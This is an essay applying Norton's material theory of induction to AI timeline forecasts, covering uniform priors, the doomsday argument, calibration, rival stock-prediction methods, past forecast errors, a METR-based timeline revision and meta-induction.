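Most published forecasts about AI come with a probability. For example, a forecaster might give an 80% chance that some model will pass 100 hours on METR's tasks by the end of November 2027. On Norton's theory, facts must license that probability as well as the prediction itself.

Some probabilities are justified by facts about the world. A radioactive atom decays at random, at a rate physicists have measured, so a physicist can give it a 50% chance of decaying within its half-life. Norton (2010), in *Cosmic Confusions*, also accepts probabilities for errors of measurement when many small, independent errors add up to a bell curve. He objects to Bayesians who use probabilities for every uncertainty, a view he sums up as "It's all probabilities".

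### Ignorance spread over a century

Suppose someone has no idea when advanced AI will arrive, except that it will be within 100 years. She treats every year alike and gives each a probability of 1%. The first ten years total 10%, so she is 90% confident that advanced AI won't arrive within ten years. That could persuade a government to put off its preparations, even though she hasn't used any facts about what slows AI down. If she had allowed 1,000 years instead of 100, her confidence would be 99%.

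Norton calls this mistake the inductive disjunctive fallacy. A disjunction joins claims with "or", as in "AI will arrive in year 11, or in year 12", and so on up to year 100. Her evidence doesn't favor any of these 90 years, but adding up 90 small probabilities makes the disjunction look well supported.

The trouble comes from a basic rule of the probability calculus:

P(*A*) + P(not-*A*) = 1.

If *A* has a low probability, not-*A* must have a high one. That is appropriate when there is evidence against *A*, but not when there is no evidence either way. Norton illustrates the difference with other universes in which Planck's constant, a basic quantity in physics, might have other values. If a known random process spreads the values widely, any narrow range is improbable and a physicist should bet against it. If nobody knows anything about what fixes the value, she has no reason to bet for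 or against that range.

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen used the same reasoning to explain why there is something instead of nothing. He argued that only one possible world has nothing in it and infinitely many have something, so if all are equally probable, the chance of nothing is zero. Van Inwagen was unhappy with his argument and asked what was wrong with it. Norton answers that no fact makes the worlds equally probable.

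An even spread also gives different probabilities depending on how the forecaster describes the problem, even when her knowledge stays the same. Suppose she knows only that the wait will be between 1 and 100 years. If she spreads her probability evenly over the wait, the chance of arrival within ten years is 9/99, or 9%. She could instead spread it evenly over the average speed of progress, meaning the fraction of today's remaining distance that AI covers each year. That fraction lies between 0.01 and 1. AI arrives within ten years if it is above 0.1, so the chance is 0.9/0.99, or 91%. Spreading her probability evenly over the logarithm of the wait gives 50%.

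Norton thinks she is right to treat the possibilities alike but wrong to express this with probabilities. He would give the same neutral value, *I*, to every claim that the evidence leaves entirely open. "Within ten years", "not within ten years" and "within 50 years" would all get *I*. Joining such claims with "or" would still give *I* unless together they covered every possibility.

A subtler argument starts from how long people have already waited. AI research began under that name in 1956, 70 years ago. Suppose advanced AI takes *T* years from then to produce, and the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in that period. The probability density of being at year 70 is then 1/*T*. If 70 years and 700 years seemed equally probable totals beforehand, then by Bayes's theorem 70 is now ten times as probable as 700, so advanced AI should be about to arrive.

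Philosophers know this as the doomsday argument, because they usually apply it to the end of the world. Norton replies that it gets something for nothing. He also shows that it breaks down when someone tries to complete it. The answer shouldn't depend on whether people count in days or years, and only a density of the form *C*/*T* has this property. But the area under that curve between *t* and any later time *T* is

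*C* ln(*T*/*t*),

which grows without limit as *T* increases, whereas a total probability has to equal 1. For the age of an oak tree the difficulty disappears, because oaks live for about 400 to 500 years, and this fact supplies a timescale.

### What Bayesians say in reply

Forecasters do know something about AI, and many Bayesians reply that an arbitrary starting point matters less as evidence comes in. Norton gives a counterexample about an unknown whole number. A Bayesian arbitrarily assigns a probability of 0.00095 to 135 and 0.00005 to 136. Evidence then rules out every other number, so her probabilities become 95% and 5%, although nothing she learned favors either number. The starting point loses its influence only if the evidence keeps distinguishing between the remaining possibilities, and little evidence today could distinguish between advanced AI arriving in 2031 and arriving in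 2032.

Other Bayesians believe that each state of evidence has one correct starting probability. Norton finds their rules for choosing it arbitrary. Yann Benétreau-Dupin has instead explored representing ignorance with a set of probability distributions. For example, the three ways of spreading probability over 1 to 100 years would give a range from 9% to 91%. Norton considers such sets a disguise that lets people keep using probabilities where a different logic applies. This is a weak objection to the practice, though it may matter to logicians, because a forecaster who reports a range of 9% to 91% correctly tells her readers that she knows very little.

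Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti also made an argument about betting. If someone sells two tickets for 10 cents each, one paying a dollar if advanced AI arrives within ten years and the other paying a dollar if it doesn't, a buyer can get both for 20 cents and collect a dollar whatever happens. To avoid certain losses, the seller must set prices that obey the probability calculus. Norton replies that any proof of this kind must assume at least as much as it proves, and that the assumptions about betting already contain the rules of probability.

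The betting argument is about the prices people quote for bets, and someone without evidence can refuse to quote one. But a government can't always refuse, because doing nothing about AI is also a gamble. If it has to choose a probability to make a decision, it should treat that probability as a choice and check whether a different one would change the decision.

Norton accepts Bayesian methods when facts about the case supply the probabilities. He praises them for combining conflicting evidence by calculation where other accounts give little guidance. He also argues that no calculus of induction can yield anything substantial from new evidence if it starts from complete neutrality. If he is right, a forecaster has to start with some facts about AI, whatever method she uses.

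### Calibration as a license

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Her record could license her next 70% forecast, much as a measured decay rate licenses a physicist's probability that an atom will decay. The licensing fact would be that her 70% forecasts on a certain kind of question come true about 70% of the time, and its domain would be questions of that kind.

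It takes many questions to establish this. If she has made 20 forecasts of 70% and is perfectly calibrated, then between 10 and 18 of them will almost certainly come true. But someone whose 70% forecasts come true only half the time has a 59% chance of landing in the same range. These figures assume the questions are independent. Twenty forecasts about AI may all depend on how fast AI progresses, so they can all fail together, and they provide much less evidence than 20 forecasts about unrelated subjects.

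A forecaster can be well calibrated without having much insight. In a town where it rains on one day in ten, someone who forecasts a 10% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

The best records come from short-term questions that people can score, like those on the forecasting platform Metaculus. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten of its professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, which is far too small a lead to be statistically significant (*p* = 0.935). That result doesn't by itself show that the two sides are equally good, since a test can fail to find a difference that exists. But the same kind of comparison found the professionals ahead by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, with statistical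 significance. It can therefore detect a large gap, and there no longer seems to be one. (Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.)

In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) describes changing his mind about AI forecasters. A year earlier, he had doubted that language models were the right tool for forecasting, because they didn't seem good at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge. The models then solved important open problems in mathematics. Because he had stated the fact his doubt relied on, he could tell when it was no longer true.

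These bots' record doesn't justify much trust in their predictions of when advanced AI will arrive. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says they match or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. He adds that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on other kinds of question, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. A question about advanced AI is even less like the questions the bots were scored on. It may take years to resolve, and no similar question has ever been scored. The same limit applies to human forecasters with excellent records in geopolitics.

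### Four ways to predict a share price

Forecasters also disagree about methods. Norton (2019), in *Stock Market Prediction*, examines a field where four rival methods have coexisted for decades, each founded on a different hypothesis about the market:

- Fundamental analysts suppose that a stock's price eventually returns to its intrinsic value.
- Chartists, or technical analysts, suppose that traders' psychology produces the patterns they look for.
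- Random-walk theorists suppose that each price change is independent of the last and comes from a probability distribution with a finite mean and variance.
- Followers of the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot suppose that prices vary by the same statistical rules over a day, a month or a year, apart from the size of the changes.

These hypotheses license different inferences from the same data. Suppose a stock's price has formed three peaks, with the tallest in the middle. Chartists call this pattern "head and shoulders" and expect the price to fall. A random-walk theorist thinks the pattern is useless for prediction, and a fundamental analyst looks at the company's dividends instead.

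Norton argues that only further facts about the market can settle the dispute, and he shows how this has already happened in one case. Under the usual random-walk model, price changes follow a bell curve. A change of more than six standard deviations is then over a million times rarer than one of more than three. Under Mandelbrot's hypothesis, the probability of a change larger than *u* is roughly

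*Cu*^(−*a*), with *a* between 0 and 2,

when *u* is large, so doubling the size makes a change less than four times rarer. Real markets have crashes, which favors Mandelbrot. Random-walk theorists came to treat the shape of the distribution as something to measure, and the two methods have nearly merged.

The other disputes continue. In 1925 the statistician Frederick Macaulay plotted several thousand coin tosses and got a graph with all the features of a stock chart. This embarrassed the chartists, but Norton points out that it didn't refute them, because traders might still leave real patterns in prices. The test is whether those patterns predict anything. Warren Buffett offered nine funds that beat the market for years as evidence that prices return to value. He said he had identified their managers as superior investors before most of their success, which answers the suspicion that he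 picked lucky winners afterward.

Norton compares competition between rival methods of prediction to a pencil balanced on its tip, since a small advantage in evidence should grow until one method wins. He admits that there is little sign of this in practice, and he blames people's reluctance to do the necessary studies or accept the results. If decades of daily stock prices haven't shown which method is best, people who have to plan for 2030 shouldn't expect the competition between methods of AI forecasting to be settled in time.

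### Four ways to forecast AI

Norton's analysis applies to AI forecasting, though he hasn't used it for that. The main forecasting methods also depend on factual hypotheses, which their users often leave unstated.

| Method | Founding hypothesis | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Trend extrapolation | What drove the past trend will keep acting in the same way | A driver, such as spending on chips, slows down |
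| Reference classes | AI shares the causes that set the frequencies in past cases | Those causes turn out to be absent in AI |
| Models of mechanism | The model includes the main causes at about their true strength | Something happens that the model made very improbable |
| Pooled judgment | Forecasters know different relevant things, and their errors mostly cancel | Most forecasters miss in the same direction |

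Pooling shows how much the founding hypothesis matters. Suppose each of *m* forecasters has a typical error of *s* years, and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is *ρ*. The typical error of their average is then

*s*√(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*m*).

With 100 forecasters and *s* at 10 years, the average is off by about 1 year if the errors are independent. If the correlation *ρ* between errors is 0.5, the average is off by about 7 years, and adding a million more forecasters would hardly reduce the error. Extra members can also make a team worse. In Wilson's comparison, the team of ten bots lost to the professionals by 0.26 points per question, while a team of all 274 lost by 12.08.

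As in the stock market, some rival methods can coexist because they suit different questions. Extrapolating a trend may be the best way to predict next year's benchmark scores but a poor way to predict what happens once AI does most AI research. Predicting that requires a model of the underlying mechanism. Forecasters can also combine methods, but the forecast then depends on the hypotheses behind each one.

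The AI Futures Project's model, for example, simulates how automating research speeds up progress, and it long used METR's time horizons as its starting point. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that nobody knows what horizon would let AI replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

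The missing fact can shift the forecast considerably. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons, including that Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, so he cut the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. At his estimated doubling time of four months, a threefold cut brings the date forward by about six months. METR's measurements determined the slope of his trend, but he chose the required horizon by his own judgment.

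### What past errors license

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were the only group whose forecasts were mostly too optimistic, and they overestimated progress only slightly.

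Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most but still too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted that AI would score 23% on a programming test by the end of 2026, but it reached 53% a year before then.

Pooling experts' forecasts didn't make them accurate. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

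We can infer that today's forecasts are also too slow only if whatever made the earlier forecasts too slow still affects them. Todd identifies two causes of his own errors. He didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought of a rise from 2% to 4% as a gain of two points, when on a logarithmic scale it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%.

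Todd says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then became more accurate. Anyone who sped up his later forecasts to allow for those mistakes would have corrected them twice. Malkiel's point about share prices therefore also applies to forecasting, because people can remove a regular error once they notice it. A critic who claims that current forecasts are too slow needs to show that forecasters are still making a particular mistake.

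The errors were also limited to benchmarks, where forecasters expected slower progress than occurred. Most of them expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now, and Todd thinks they were right. So their record gives no direct reason to predict that AI will transform the economy sooner than forecasters now expect.

A group's record can also look different depending on what people measure. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (April 2025) listed "previous forecasting successes" among the grounds for a scenario in which AI quickly becomes superhuman. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for AI to match people in general, but their median dates were later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to about 75%.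 By November, however, the group believed that AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the scenario. Both results can be right, because a group can overestimate how fast test scores will rise and underestimate how fast research will be automated.

### The forecast that moved in November

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a large revision to their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial, deliberate slowdown. The term roughly means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

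Their most important evidence is a METR study of Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined index of tests, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about how hard the questions were gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that changes in the growth of training compute couldn't explain the speedup, but the public version of its report leaves out the evidence for this. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026.

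If 80% of the extra 0.9 comes from AI, then AI alone makes progress

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

times as fast, the figure that Lifland and colleagues use. With METR's lowest and highest estimates, the same calculation gives about 1.1 and 2.5. A speedup of 1.1 would hardly justify a dramatic revision.

This is the right kind of evidence, because it concerns the mechanism that could bring advanced AI early and measures results instead of enthusiasm. But the forecast relies on the claim that extra compute wasn't the cause and on METR's guess about AI's share, and outsiders can't check either one well.

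The revision also reveals a problem with the earlier probabilities. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast put the chance of a speedup of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. If METR is right, either something very unlikely happened or the model was wrong. A model of this kind gets its probabilities partly from people's judgments about quantities that nobody has measured. That low probability may therefore have reflected a lack of evidence for such a speedup, which Norton would distinguish from evidence against one.

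Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake without reaching a firm conclusion. They still used the model, keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and got a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. This is sound only if the model is right about what follows a speedup it failed to predict. When they also required the simulations to match a smaller speedup in May 2026, the median date moved later.

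The forecasters also use methods other than this model. Extrapolating the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", meaning its judgment about which research is worth doing, gives July or September 2027. An extrapolation of how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks gives late 2027, and one based on how much faster staff say AI makes them gives mid-2028. The agreement is reassuring, but less so than if the methods were independent. Several of them use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own reports, so an error in either would shift several dates together.

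METR's study is a good reason to think that advanced AI will come sooner than the group expected in August, but it doesn't justify the particular range of 35–65%, because there is no set of similar forecasts in which such events happened about half the time, and no physical process with known chances. The range is best understood as the judgment of a few well-informed people about how much to rely on a partly hidden study.

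### Weighting methods by their success

If nobody can tell which method's hypothesis is true, it may still be possible to choose between the methods by their track records. Gerhard Schurz and Paul Thorn defend a rule called meta-induction, which applies induction to methods of prediction instead of to events. Before each new question, the meta-inductivist takes a weighted average of every available method's prediction, giving more weight to methods that have done better than her own past forecasts and none to those that have done worse.

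Schurz proved a striking result about this rule. Suppose there are *m* methods, and a score from 0 to 1 measures the error of each prediction. After *n* questions, the meta-inductivist's average error exceeds that of the best method by at most

√(*m*/*n*).

This gap shrinks to zero as *n* grows. The proof requires a fixed, finite list of methods whose predictions she can see in advance, and she must learn the answers to the questions so that she can update the weights. It also requires a measure of error that never gives an average of several predictions a larger penalty than the average of their separate penalties. It doesn't assume that nature is uniform, that the best method stays the best, or that any method is good.

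Schurz and Thorn think meta-induction complements the material theory. On their view, facts can justify inferences within a subject, while meta-induction provides a universal justification for trusting methods that have worked. Norton denies that his theory needs meta-induction, because he thinks facts about a domain determine whether any general method of induction applies there.

That view suggests that Schurz's theorem alone doesn't justify a meta-inductivist in expecting her next forecast to be accurate. The theorem is deductive, so it holds even in a world where every method fails, and there she does about as badly as the best of them. To expect accuracy, she also needs a fact that explains why some method on her list will do well. If she has many questions to answer, though, the theorem does give her a good reason to prefer her weighted average to picking one method and sticking with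 it.

The formula shows that the rule guarantees little for an event that has never happened. With the four methods of AI forecasting and 10,000 scored questions, her average error would be at most 0.02 higher than the best method's. With 100 questions, the limit is 0.2. The first arrival of advanced AI is only one question, so the limit is 2, which guarantees nothing because the largest possible error is 1. The answer to that question also comes too late to improve the forecast.

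She could set the weights using other questions, such as the ones Todd scored. Her rule would favor whoever predicted the fastest progress if she used FrontierMath, and people who expected little change if she used employment and economic output. The four methods would get different weights in each case, and the theorem doesn't determine which weights she should use for advanced AI. She needs a fact of analogy to choose, such as evidence that whatever makes a method good at predicting mathematics scores also makes it good at predicting when AI can do an expert's whole job.
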